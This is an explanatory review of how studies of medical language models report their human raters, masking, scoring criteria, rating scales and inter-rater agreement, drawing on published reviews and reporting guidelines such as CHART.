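# Reporting Standards for Evaluations of Medical Language Models: What Studies Should Disclose About Raters and Criteria

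## Human evaluation of medical language models and what a report of it is for

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are well-known examples. Patients ask them about symptoms and recovery, and clinicians try them for diagnosis, teaching and note-writing. To find out how good the answers are, researchers often ask people, usually clinicians, to read and score them. This is called human evaluation, and a person who scores is a rater (papers also use evaluator, assessor, annotator or grader). Most readers see the published paper but not the raters or their score sheets, so they can judge the scores only as far as the paper explains how the raters arrived at them.

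Multiple-choice questions need no rater, because a computer can compare the chosen option with an answer key. Free text is harder to score, because two good replies to a question about a swollen wound may share hardly any wording, and a reply that closely resembles a good one may contain a dangerous error. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, tested software that measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. Three specialist physicians scored 175 answers from seven models for accuracy. The researchers took the best-scoring model's answers as references and ran four similarity measures on the rest. Correlations with the physicians' scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.41, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Several measures also gave fairly high marks to the model that the physicians had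 placed last. GPT-4 did much better as a scorer, with a correlation of 0.76 when it was given the reference answer, but the researchers still needed the physicians' scores to judge its accuracy.

Models can also score so high on closed questions that the scores don't distinguish them. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks*, tested nine models on 200 questions. Final answers to the 157 closed-ended questions were exactly right 97.2% of the time, with no detectable difference between models. Specialists' accuracy ratings on the 43 open-ended questions differed somewhat more between models, though still modestly.

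### From question set to mean score

Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, describe one such evaluation in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Lumbar fusion is an operation that joins vertebrae in the lower back. Three neurosurgeons each drafted 25 questions that their own patients often ask afterwards. They pooled the 75, merged duplicates, ranked the rest by number of nominations and by Google search interest, and agreed on 30. In March and April 2026 the first author put each question once to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, producing 90 answers. The prompt was always the same and asked for warning signs.

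The next step was masking (also called blinding), which means hiding from raters which model or person wrote an answer. The first author removed identifying details, shuffled the answers, gave them a uniform layout and kept the key until scoring was over. Three other neurosurgeons, who had neither written the questions nor co-authored the paper, then scored all 90 answers independently.

The raters scored five criteria: accuracy, clarity, completeness, relevance and patient safety. A criterion is a quality that a rater judges (papers also say dimension or indicator). The rating scale, the set of ratings a rater may give, ran from 1 to 4, and each point had an anchor, a written description of what that point means. For accuracy, a 2 meant a partially correct answer with an important error or omission, and a 3 meant a mostly correct answer with only a minor imprecision. The five criteria and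 their anchors made up the study's rubric, a written scoring scheme that breaks a judgement into stated items or levels. The raters also had written notes, for example that an answer should not lose points for giving a range where the right advice depends on the patient.

A reference standard is what an answer must match to count as correct, such as a guideline or an expert's own answer. Kara and Işık built no answer key because no single guideline covers the whole subject. Their raters relied on published evidence and accepted practice. Where specific guidance was missing, they used the routine protocol of Kara and Işık's institution. Xie and colleagues prepared reference answers, which three neurologists reviewed.

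Each lumbar-fusion answer had three accuracy ratings. Kara and Işık averaged them, then averaged across the 30 questions, which gave 3.69 for Gemini, 3.76 for ChatGPT and 3.84 for Claude. They used no adjudication, meaning no procedure for settling disagreements between raters. In the Parkinson's study, two specialists scored every answer and a third settled their differences. *Performance of a Small Language Model Versus a Large Language Model* used three graders and a three-point scale for answers to glaucoma questions. It took the most common rating, or the lowest if all three differed. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 therefore became a 1, where averaging would have produced a 2.

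These choices matter most for the rare bad answer. One neurosurgeon gave Gemini's advice on wound discharge a 2 for both accuracy and safety. The other two gave it 3s or 4s, so both averages stayed at 3.0 or above. Readers know of the low scores only because Kara and Işık also counted individual ratings of 2 or less, an analysis they added when revising the paper.

### Reliability and validity

A mean score of 3.84 is reliable if other raters would have given the same score, and valid if it measures the quality it is named for. *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)* (Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out an international group's terms for such properties, and notes that a "true" score in the theory behind reliability refers to consistency, not accuracy. Three raters who share the same outdated belief about antibiotics, for example,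 can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

The accuracy scores in the lumbar-fusion study had low reliability. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, was 0.25 for a single rater and 0.50 for the average of three raters. These low values may partly reflect how little the answers differed, since 207 of the 270 accuracy ratings were the maximum. Whatever the cause, small gaps between the three models' means deserve little weight, and Kara and Işık found no significant difference in accuracy.

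In the Parkinson's study, the raters' accuracy scores matched exactly for 88.4% of answers and never differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. The scores themselves are harder to interpret. Depending on the model, 73.5% to 88.0% of answers received a 4, although nearly all the final answers to closed questions were exactly right. Raters judged the explanation as well as the final answer, so a 4 may reflect small faults in the explanation, but the specialists may equally have shared a reluctance to award a 5. High agreement is consistent with both possibilities. Longer answers also earned higher marks for clinical reasoning and overall quality, though not for accuracy, and it is hard to know whether they contained better reasoning or merely looked thorough.

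Medical benchmarks have this problem too. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) takes the term "construct validity" from psychological testing, where it means a test's ability to measure the concept it is meant to measure. The paper compares popular medical benchmarks, many drawn from licensing exams, with real clinical data and reports significant gaps.

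"Reliability" has a second meaning in this literature. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) use it to mean whether people can trust a model's answers, with accuracy, clarity and safety among its components. A paper that reports "high reliability" in that sense may not report whether its raters agreed.

### Guidelines, frameworks and instruments

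Papers on human evaluation cite three kinds of document, and often treat them as interchangeable.

A reporting guideline is a list of what authors must state in a paper. *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the minimum information, agreed on by experts through a formal process, that readers need to understand what investigators did and assess the risk of bias. The first, CONSORT, appeared in 1996 for clinical trials; CHART and TRIPOD-LLM now cover studies of language models. These guidelines do not prescribe how to run a study, so an author who used one untrained rater can satisfy an item on raters by reporting that.

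An evaluation framework gives advice on how to run an evaluation. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and proposed a framework called QUEST. They offer 17 criteria to choose from and recommend at least 130 outputs for tools that support clinical decisions and six raters for clinical applications. They also recommend that raters train first and repeat the scoring until they reach a set level of agreement. A team could follow all of this advice and still publish very little about how it ran the evaluation.

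A scoring instrument is the form a rater fills in. DISCERN, from 1998, is a 16-item questionnaire for judging written information about treatment choices. PEMAT-P is used to judge how understandable and actionable patient materials are. Before anyone can rely on an instrument, its developers have to test whether it captures the intended quality, whether users understand it, and whether different raters get similar results. The results of those tests do not automatically apply to a new use. For example, DISCERN has items on sources, dates and alternative treatments, which a chatbot's reply to one question about showering generally lacks. Kara and Işık therefore kept only the principles that fitted and added patient safety. They acknowledged that nobody had validated the resulting four-item form.

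Researchers often confuse reporting checklists with tools for grading quality. In their overview of "specialized frameworks", Tam and colleagues list DISCERN and PEMAT-P alongside METRICS, a checklist for designing and reporting studies of AI in healthcare. *Quality of Reporting and Study Design of CKD Cohort Studies Assessing Mortality* notes that researchers have often misused STROBE, a reporting guideline for observational research, to grade studies' methods. Logullo and colleagues object even to scoring a checklist as a percentage and calling the result reporting quality. One team may call 70% adherence good while another requires 80%, and as far as they know, developers had not validated the checklists as measuring tools. The one exception they cite is TRIPOD, a guideline for prediction models, whose developers wrote a separate scoring form that splits checklist items into yes-or-no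 questions, though this form still measures only reporting.

### Good reports of weak studies, and the reverse

The lumbar-fusion paper is a full report of a study with serious weaknesses. It discloses the low agreement, the missing answer key, the unvalidated form and the single answer collected per question. It also notes that the prompt asked for warning signs, so the safety scores cannot show whether a model would mention them unasked. Nearly all of these disclosures would earn credit on a checklist. They don't make the scores more dependable, but they let a reader discount the scores by roughly the right amount.

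The best evidence that sound methods can go unreported comes from clinical trials, where researchers can compare papers with the original protocols. In *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004) did this for 56 cancer trials by one American research group. Every trial had adequate allocation concealment, meaning that whoever enrolled a patient could not know in advance which treatment came next. Only 24 of the 58 resulting papers mentioned it, so a reader who took silence as proof of bad practice would have misjudged most of the trials. The investigators had calculated a sample size beforehand in 44 trials, but only nine papers reported the calculation.

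It would be just as wrong to assume that whatever a paper leaves out was done properly. The cancer group put its protocols through several rounds of review, and Soares and colleagues caution that its trials may not be typical. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (2005) covers 102 trials approved by committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. In 96 of them, the published paper left concealment unclear. The protocols showed adequate concealment in only 15 of those 96 and were also unclear in 80. Under a looser definition, the adequate share was still only 33 of 83. So when a paper omits a method, readers usually can't tell whether it was adequate. Human evaluations may have no protocol to consult either (Kara and Işık registered none), which leaves the paper as the only record. Logullo and colleagues quote the statistician Douglas Altman's rule that authors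 should tell readers explicitly what they did, so that nobody has to infer it.

### A sentence to test

Consider an invented result, of a kind that could appear in an abstract:

> Three physicians rated 100 answers for accuracy on a five-point scale; the mean was 4.2.

It is close to real ones. Zhao and colleagues also had three physicians rate accuracy on a five-point scale, and GPT-4's answers averaged 4.77. But they add that the three were board-certified pediatric hematologists and oncologists with expertise in the diseases concerned, that masking was in place, and what "accuracy" covered. From the invented sentence alone, a reader cannot tell:

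- what the physicians specialised in, how the researchers found them, and whether they had written the questions or the paper;
- whether they knew which model, or which person, had written each answer;
- whether all three scored all 100 answers or divided them up;
- whether "accuracy" included omissions, outdated advice or potential for harm, and what separated a 3 from a 4;
- what they checked the answers against, if anything;
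- what instructions, worked examples or practice they had beforehand;
- how far they agreed, and what happened when they did not;
- whether a language model did any part of the scoring.

The mean also does not show how the scores were spread. Suppose each of 100 answers has a single final score. A mean of 4.2 could come from eighty 4s and twenty 5s, or from eighty 5s and twenty 1s. If a 1 stands for a completely inaccurate answer, as it did for Zhao and colleagues, a model with the second set of scores got one question in five completely wrong.

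## How much published studies leave out

Four research teams have checked how often published studies report details about their raters and criteria. Three of the teams reviewed healthcare studies. Tam and colleagues covered 142 studies, and Yang and colleagues covered 71. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, covered 137 studies of chatbots that summarise clinical evidence or give health advice. The CHART reporting guideline grew out of their review.

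The fourth sample comes from computational linguistics, not medicine. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from conferences in that field, commonly on dialogue systems, summarisation and the safety of model outputs. They asked more detailed questions about raters and their instructions than the healthcare reviewers did, so their results are useful here, although authors in medical journals may have different reporting habits. They give no separate figures for medical papers, but they cite a 2025 healthcare review by Awasthi and colleagues as evidence that medical evaluations also lack standard procedures.

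The counts suggest that authors nearly always name their criteria and usually say something about who the raters were. They are much less likely to report masking, training, the instructions raters received or how closely the raters agreed.

### How each team chose and coded its papers

| Team | Sources and dates | Papers | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | MEDLINE, Embase and Web of Science, searched on October 27, 2023 | 137 | Two researchers screened independently; the article does not state who extracted the data |
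| Tam and colleagues | PubMed, January 2018 to February 22, 2024 | 142 | The main article does not state who coded the studies |
| Yang and colleagues | Four databases plus Google Scholar, January 2016 to July 2025 | 71 | One researcher extracted the data and a second checked them |
| Mei and colleagues | Six computational linguistics conferences, 2024 and 2025 | 284 | Five trained coders, mostly one per paper |

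Tam and colleagues left out preprints, letters and 42 articles they could not obtain. They looked for studies that explicitly discussed their evaluation methods, and gave weight to methodological detail when reading the full texts. Their sample therefore probably over-represents well-described evaluations, and the gaps in healthcare research as a whole may be wider than their figures suggest. Their main article also doesn't report a measure of how closely the coders agreed, although they looked for this kind of detail in the studies they reviewed.

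Yang and colleagues started from 4,347 records and kept studies in which people judged whether a model's answers were trustworthy. At the full-text stage, they excluded 105 reports that were mainly about choosing or tuning a model. They found no eligible study from before 2023. Huo and colleagues screened 7,752 records and included 137 studies. Their entry criteria did not require human raters, so these studies are not strictly a sample of human evaluations.

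Mei and colleagues began with 9,172 papers. Keyword searches and a majority vote among three language models reduced these to 1,891 that seemed to combine long free-text output with human evaluation. The team drew 356 for manual coding, and the coders found that 72 did not belong. For each of the remaining 284 papers, a coder answered 37 questions. Twenty of the questions concerned details that matter for reproducing a human evaluation, such as the number of raters or the guidelines they followed. When a paper described several human evaluations, the coder looked only at the first.

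### Raters, masking and training

Tam and colleagues found explicit statements that raters were masked in 41 of the 142 studies they reviewed (29%) and not masked in 20 (14%). They found no explicit information about masking in 80 (56%). These counts add up to 141, and Tam and colleagues do not explain the missing study. The true share of studies with masked raters could range from 29%, if none of the 80 used masking, to 85%, if all of them did.

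Some of the 80 studies may have had little to mask. When raters score only one chatbot's answers, they have no sources to tell apart, and the researchers may not think to mention masking. Tam and colleagues do not count these studies separately. Readers would still want to know whether the raters knew that a chatbot had written the answers, since a rater who distrusts chatbots might give lower scores.

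Authors describe the raters themselves more often. In studies of tools for clinicians, Tam and colleagues found detailed accounts of raters' education, specialty, experience and position. Yang and colleagues found that only three of 71 studies left unclear who the raters were. They counted a study as unclear if its authors didn't describe the raters at all or called them clinicians without naming a specialty.

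Even a large study can omit the number of raters. Tam and colleagues describe one that used Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to evaluate 2,995 sentences. Seven different people scored each sentence, but the study did not describe in detail how many people took part overall. One careless rater could affect every sentence's average if the same seven people scored them all, but only a small share of the averages if several hundred people divided the work.

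How often studies report rater training is harder to quantify. Tam and colleagues could not tell whether raters had received adequate training and worked examples, because authors did not report enough about either. They give no count, and note only that a limited number of studies included the checklists their authors had written for raters. Yang and colleagues did not list training, masking or agreement among the data they extracted, so the low figures in their review don't show how often authors report any of these. They did record the weaknesses that authors acknowledged in their own studies, and some authors named insufficient rater training as a reason scores varied, so readers can at least take it into account.

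The computational linguistics papers show a similar pattern. Mei and colleagues found that 77% gave the number of raters and 71% gave some of their background, such as education or language. Only 22% described any step to ensure the quality of the ratings, such as training, pilot studies or repeated checks.

### Criteria, instructions and agreement

Five of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed gave no definitions at all for their criteria, including two of the 26 clinical studies and three of the 45 on public health. Yang and colleagues add that some other studies did not define their criteria or scoring methods clearly enough, so the reviewers had to use their own judgement to classify them. A study could also count as having definitions without explaining its scale. Adding to the invented sentence that accuracy meant "factual correctness" would define the criterion, but a reader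 would still not know what separated a 3 from a 4.

The coding by Mei and colleagues shows more fully what studies usually report alongside a criterion's name. The table lists the items most directly related to raters and their scores.

| What authors report | Share of 284 papers |
|---|---|
| The criteria | 98% |
| The number of outputs scored | 85% |
| The number of raters | 77% |
| Any background information about raters | 71% |
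| A reason for the choice of criteria or procedure | 52% |
| Task guidelines for raters | 52% |
| A measure of agreement | 46% |
| Where they recruited raters | 35% |
| How they handled disagreements | 30% |
| An image or the code of the scoring interface | 28% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of ratings | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| The number of outputs used to measure agreement | 17% |
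| Rules for including or excluding raters | 14% |

Nearly every paper names what the raters judged, but only about half include the guidelines the raters worked from. Without those guidelines, a reader has to guess whether "accuracy" covered omissions or only false statements.

Among papers with more than one rater, 51% included a measure of agreement between raters. Far fewer stated how many outputs the measure covered, although a figure from 20 outputs is much less certain than one from 200. In healthcare, the closest thing to a count of studies reporting agreement is Tam and colleagues' list of the statistical methods that appeared most often in their 142 studies. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, appeared in five and the intraclass correlation in three. Other studies may have reported agreement in another way, such as a plain percentage, and Tam and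 colleagues do not state how many reported none.

The median paper in Mei and colleagues' sample included 7 of the 20 items. Five papers included more than 13, and none included all 20. Mei and colleagues do not expect every item to apply to every study, but they think most human evaluations should report about 15 or 16.

### The model and the questions put to it

A rater's scores apply to answers from a specific version of a model. Companies update their chatbots, so readers need to know the version to tell which system was scored. Huo and colleagues found that only one of 137 studies fully described the version. Thirty-six studies (26%) described none of the model's characteristics, and 121 (88%) did not explain why that model was chosen.

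*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (The CHART Collaborative, 2025), which sets out the CHART checklist, adds from the same review that fewer than 40% of the studies reported key details of how researchers questioned the chatbots, such as the date, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. Authors seldom published the prompts and answers. Without the answers, readers have to rely on the raters' judgement and cannot check, for example, whether a reply rated 5 for safety tells the patient when to call a doctor.

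Huo and colleagues also report that 64.5% of the studies used a subjective standard to judge whether a chatbot had done well. This figure describes the studies' methods, not information missing from their reports.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

Combining these reviews into a single figure for how much authors leave out would mean very little, because their samples overlap and differ in kind. The reviews by Tam and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues both include a study by Wu and colleagues of ChatGPT's answers to common questions from people with epilepsy, so a pooled figure would count it twice. One review's sample consists of papers by computer scientists, and another's includes studies that may have had no human raters.

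The teams also asked different questions, even where their categories sound alike. About 93% of the studies in Yang and colleagues' review defined at least some of their criteria, while 52% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample included guidelines for raters. This difference does not show that medical authors report more. Defining a criterion may take one sentence in a methods section, and authors who do so may still leave out guidelines, which tell raters how to carry out the task.

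How strictly a review team codes studies can matter more than either of these differences. Huo and colleagues examined how 137 studies described their models. If a study must fully describe the model's version to pass, 136 (99%) fail. If describing any characteristic of the model is enough, 36 (26%) fail.

Mei and colleagues' coders gave credit for any information about an item, without judging whether it was sufficient. For instance, describing the raters only as students earned a paper credit for background information. As a result, the percentages understate how much a reader would still need to know, and Mei and colleagues call their account of the gaps conservative.

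Another feature of the coding makes the gap look wider than it is. The coders used one answer, "No or N/A", both for details that a paper left out and for details that did not apply. A study with one rater has no agreement to report, but it was still coded "No or N/A" on that item. The effect there is modest, because the share of papers reporting agreement rises only from 46% to 51% when single-rater papers are excluded. It may be larger for items such as recruitment rules, which matter less when the authors do the rating themselves. For details that almost every human evaluation has, such as the number of raters and their instructions, the lenient coding matters more than the combined answer, and the real gap is probably wider than the table shows.

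The figures also contain some coding error. Mei and colleagues compared three coders' answers on five papers from the training period with the two lead authors' answers. On yes-or-no questions, the answers matched 81% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, which is usually called moderate agreement. Sampling adds uncertainty of up to about three percentage points. The difference between 52% for guidelines and 46% for agreement is too small to rely on heavily, but the difference between 98% for criteria and 22% for quality steps is large enough.

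None of the healthcare reviews can show whether CHART has changed what studies report. The guideline appeared on August 1, 2025, and the most recent review, by Yang and colleagues, covers studies published through July 31. Mei and colleagues looked for a trend in their own field by having a language model code a larger set of papers from 2023 to 2025. Authors reported the items about as often at the end as at the beginning.

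### "Not reported" and "not done"

Researchers may have taken a step that their paper does not report. If they write nothing about training, they may have trained their raters for a week and left this out to save space, or sent out a spreadsheet with no explanation. They may also have thought that the question did not apply. Occasionally they cannot know the answer. Huo and colleagues looked for technical details such as the number of layers in a model, but almost all the studies used closed models, for which outside researchers can report such details only if the company publishes them.

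Reviewers can easily mistake steps that papers don't report for steps that researchers didn't take. Mei and colleagues write that quality control is "rarely employed", but their evidence is that 22% of papers describe steps to ensure quality and 6% describe filtering out poor data. Researchers may take such steps more often than they report them. Mei and colleagues also write that no paper used a power analysis, a calculation of how large a sample a study needs, when strictly no paper reported one. In the cancer trials that Soares and colleagues examined, most investigators had made such a calculation beforehand, but few papers mentioned it.

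How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's score of 4.2 should not assume that the raters were unaware of the source if the study does not report it, and should allow for the possibility that this knowledge influenced the score. Someone who wants to know how often researchers mask their raters can conclude much less from a missing report. Most of the 80 studies in Tam and colleagues' review that do not mention masking may well have done without it, since researchers who masked their raters would want credit for it. But the cancer investigators also had every reason to mention their sound methods and often did not.

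Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter for a given study:

- **Appendices.** In Mei and colleagues' sample, 20% of papers had the details of the human evaluation only in an appendix. A reviewer who read just the main text would have recorded those details as missing.
- **Documents from before the scoring.** A dated protocol or ethics application can show what the researchers planned, though not whether they kept to the plan.
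- **The raters' own materials.** An instruction sheet shows what the raters were supposed to do, and the file of answers they received shows whether it carried the models' names.
- **Individual scores.** A table with one row for each rater and answer shows how many people took part and whether everyone scored everything. It also lets a reader calculate agreement when the authors have not. It cannot show whether the raters had any training.
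- **The authors' replies to questions.** These may be the only source for an informal training session, but they depend on memory, and authors have an interest in how their study looks. None of the four teams describes contacting authors in its methods.

The simplest solution is for authors to state what they did not do. In Tam and colleagues' review, 20 studies stated explicitly that the raters were not masked. Some recent studies that followed CHART are similarly direct. *Performance of large language models in reporting oral health concerns* (2025) states that the two examiners who asked ChatGPT and Gemini for common questions about the oral side effects of treatment for head and neck cancer knew which model they were using. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* (2026) states that the colorectal specialists who assessed its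 75 answers about rectal prolapse were masked. Such statements need little space, though a few examples cannot show that reporting has improved in general.

Disclosures need careful wording. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* (2026) compares four chatbots' answers to 15 questions about phimosis, a condition in which the foreskin is too tight to pull back. The researchers followed CHART "where the available study records permitted". They clearly state that they performed no power calculation and explain why. But they also write that no protocol "was documented", which could mean either that they had no plan before they began or that they had one and kept no record of it.

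## Criteria and rating scales

If researchers give raters only the name of a criterion, such as "accuracy", each rater has to decide alone whether a missing warning makes an answer inaccurate, whether a guideline outranks the rater's own practice, and how to score an answer that is right about nine things and wrong about one.

### What a full definition contains

A full definition of a criterion states the quality raters should judge, how it differs from similar qualities, the reference standard, and a rule for mixed cases, such as a correct answer with one dangerous omission.

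Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) cover all four in *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice*. They asked four chatbots for dietary advice for 36 invented patients with cirrhosis, the advanced stage of chronic liver disease. Three clinicians scored the 144 answers against checklists of seven items, each worth one point. To earn the point for adequate protein, an answer had to give a target of about 1.2 to 1.5 grams per kilogram of body weight a day, or an equivalent daily amount. Advice to eat "adequate protein" without a number did not earn the point. The target came from international nutrition and liver guidelines.

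Small frequent meals, a late-evening snack and avoiding long fasts counted as separate practices, so general advice to eat regularly did not automatically earn credit for all three. An answer that gave both correct and conflicting advice on the same item got a 0 unless it explicitly corrected the wrong statement. Reviewers could give credit only for what an answer actually stated.

Liu and colleagues also disclose that they refined these rules after collecting all the answers, then locked the scoring manual before a new round of masked scoring. Readers need to know this order because researchers who can see the answers while writing the rules can unintentionally favour one model.

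A study may need only one sentence to define the boundary of a criterion. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical question answering in Bangla, physicians compared each model's answer with an expert's. They were instructed not to mark an answer down for different wording if its clinical content was accurate and complete.

General frameworks seldom go this far. Tam and colleagues adapted most of the definitions in their QUEST framework from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. They define accuracy as factually correct, precise and free of errors, and list "omission" among its related concepts. But their comprehensiveness criterion also requires an answer to cover all critical aspects of the question, so a rater could mark down a missing warning under either criterion or both.

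### One answer, two scores

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen would help an aching knee. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen reduces joint pain and swelling, gives the usual over-the-counter dose, and suggests taking it with food and seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than ten days. Each statement is true of adults in general, but the reply omits that ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding.

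Here are two possible definitions of "accuracy" on a five-point scale:

| | Definition A | Definition B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The statements in the answer are true | The advice is right for this patient |
| Boundaries | Omissions count under completeness | Omissions count if they could change what the patient should do |
| Reference standard | A standard drug reference | The same reference, including its list of interactions |
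| Mixed cases | Raters deduct points only for false statements | A dangerous omission limits the score to 2 |
| Score for the reply | 5 | 2 |

Both definitions are defensible. Definition A is easier to apply but needs a second criterion to cover the missing warning. Definition B covers the missing warning, but readers cannot tell from a low score whether the model stated something false or left something out.

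The choice of definition can also change a study's headline result. The invented study of 100 answers had a mean accuracy of 4.2. If ten of those answers had scored 5 under definition A despite an omission like this one, definition B would lower the mean to 3.9 for the same answers.

### The same word for different qualities

Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria in 71 healthcare studies by definition as well as by name. They found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies, completeness in others and clarity in others. A reader who compared usefulness scores from two of these studies could therefore be comparing one chatbot's completeness with another's clarity.

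Definitions of accuracy also varied. Forty-five studies defined it as factual correctness, 12 as agreement with guidelines or medical literature, 10 as support from credible sources, and four as being up to date, with some studies combining several of these. Twelve studies included potential harm in their definition of safety, but only one study looked for appropriate warnings. Raters in other studies might still have caught the missing warfarin warning when rating completeness.

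A single definition can also mix two qualities. Tam and colleagues describe "agreement" as consistency with established facts, and add that an answer should not contradict itself. It is unclear how a rater should score an answer that follows a guideline in its first paragraph and contradicts it in its last, or one that is consistently wrong.

### Scale formats and anchors

Yang and colleagues also counted the scoring methods the studies used for their criteria. Their main category is the Likert scale, a graded scale that often runs from "disagree" to "agree", though medical papers use the name for almost any numbered rating scale. The table shows the sum of their figures for clinical and public health studies.

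| Format | Studies (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Five-point Likert scale | 24 (34%) |
| Rubric written by the researchers | 23 (32%) |
| Two or more methods combined | 14 (20%) |
| Six-point Likert scale | 6 (8%) |
| Three-point Likert scale | 5 (7%) |
| Validated instrument | 2 (3%) |
| Checklist | 2 (3%) |
| Four-, ten- or twelve-point Likert scale | 1 each |

A study could count in more than one row. The two studies counted under validated instruments did not combine them with another method. Some of the 14 studies that combined methods may also have used a validated instrument. Yang and colleagues give the example of a five-point scale used alongside the Global Quality Scale, a single overall rating.

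The meaning of each point on a rating scale matters more than the number of points. Some studies in the review reported that raters had trouble telling neighbouring points apart. Anchors, the written descriptions of scale points, are supposed to prevent this, but many scales have them for only some points. DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging information about treatments, ends with an overall rating from 1 to 5. *An instrument for judging the quality of written consumer health information* (University of Oxford, 1997) describes the low end of this scale as "serious or extensive shortcomings", the middle as "potentially important but not serious shortcomings", and the high end as "minimal shortcomings", so raters have to interpret 2 and 4 themselves.

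Raters tend to differ on the points between anchors. In *An infodemiology study on exploring the quality and reliability of colorectal cancer immunotherapy information*, investigators using DISCERN agreed on what counted as a definite yes or a definite no, but varied in their scores from 2 to 4. The two physicians who scored answers for *BanTMedQA* gave the same rating 62.5% of the time and were within one point of each other 93.8% of the time, so they differed by exactly one point on about 31% of answers. A one-point difference is serious if a 3 means "safe to use with minor corrections" and a 2 means "unsafe", but readers can't tell whether it is serious if the points have no anchors.

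Averaging ratings is also a problem because it treats the gaps between points on the scale as equal. Ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 3, but not necessarily by as much as a 3 is better than a 2. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of methods for evaluating computer-written text, reports the objection that most statistical measures are unsuitable for such data. Researchers still average ratings because means are compact and easy to compare. A paper can easily reduce the problem by reporting the number of ratings at each point.

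*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports counts of the ratings as well as their means. Mean completeness was 4.00 for the model's notes and 4.16 for physicians' notes. Of the 150 completeness ratings of the model's notes, 12 were 2s, compared with three for the physicians' notes. Neither kind of note received a correctness rating below 3. The means alone would not show that the model's weak notes were incomplete more often than incorrect.

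### Yes/no items and smaller units

A yes/no item has only one boundary to define. Researchers can replace one broad question, such as how accurate an answer is, with several narrow ones, such as whether it gives a protein target in grams. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) similarly advises against Likert scales for truthfulness and suggests that raters extract the facts from a text and verify each one.

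Experiments only partly support this advice. *GENIE* (2021), a project to standardise human evaluation of generated text outside medicine, ran the same question-answering evaluation with a yes/no scale and a five-point Likert scale on three different days. Results were broadly stable across days on both scales, and slightly more stable for the averaged Likert scores. The experiment gives no reason to think that a yes/no format is better in itself, although stability across days is not the same as agreement between individual raters.

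The amount of text that raters judge at a time may matter more. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real patient questions, each with one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians scored the answers, three for each answer. They scored some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, for up to six sentences, and later switched methods. Both methods used a five-point scale, which the researchers afterwards reduced to three points because the finer distinctions had added variation without adding information. They also converted the sentence scores into a pass or fail for each answer. An answer failed on correctness if any sentence was incorrect, and passed on relevance if at least one sentence was relevant.

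The table shows agreement between physicians, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sentence column has two figures because the researchers calculated agreement for both the three-point scores and the pass-or-fail results.

| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 |

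Physicians agreed more about correctness when they judged single sentences than when they judged whole answers, but much less about relevance, which depends on the whole answer. Part of the gain for correctness may be because nearly every sentence was correct, which left little to disagree about. Agreement about risks was low either way. Bologna and colleagues think this is because raters have to work out what an answer should have mentioned. Someone who read the invented warfarin reply one sentence at a time would find nothing wrong with any sentence.

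Scoring individual sentences also took longer, at about 460 seconds per answer compared with 239 for scoring the answer as a whole. Scoring only three sentences cut the time to roughly that of scoring a whole answer, and the results correlated strongly with those from scoring six sentences.

The two methods ranked the sources differently for correctness. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' answers scored lowest, at 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When raters judged sentences, the physicians' answers scored highest, at 0.99, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. The physicians wrote the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers favoured longer ones. Raters may also have marked down short answers for omissions, which sentence scoring doesn't measure. In either case, a paper that reported a correctness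 score without stating whether raters judged whole answers or sentences would omit a detail that can change which source ranks first.

Raters can also disagree widely on yes/no items. In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, three clinicians judged questions that GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 had written for patients to ask about their laboratory tests. Two clinicians marked at least 97% of each model's questions as clinically valid, but the third accepted 61% of GPT-4o's and 43% of Llama 3.2's. All three accepted every question as clearly phrased. Both items used the same format, so the disagreement more likely came from how each clinician understood "clinical validity".

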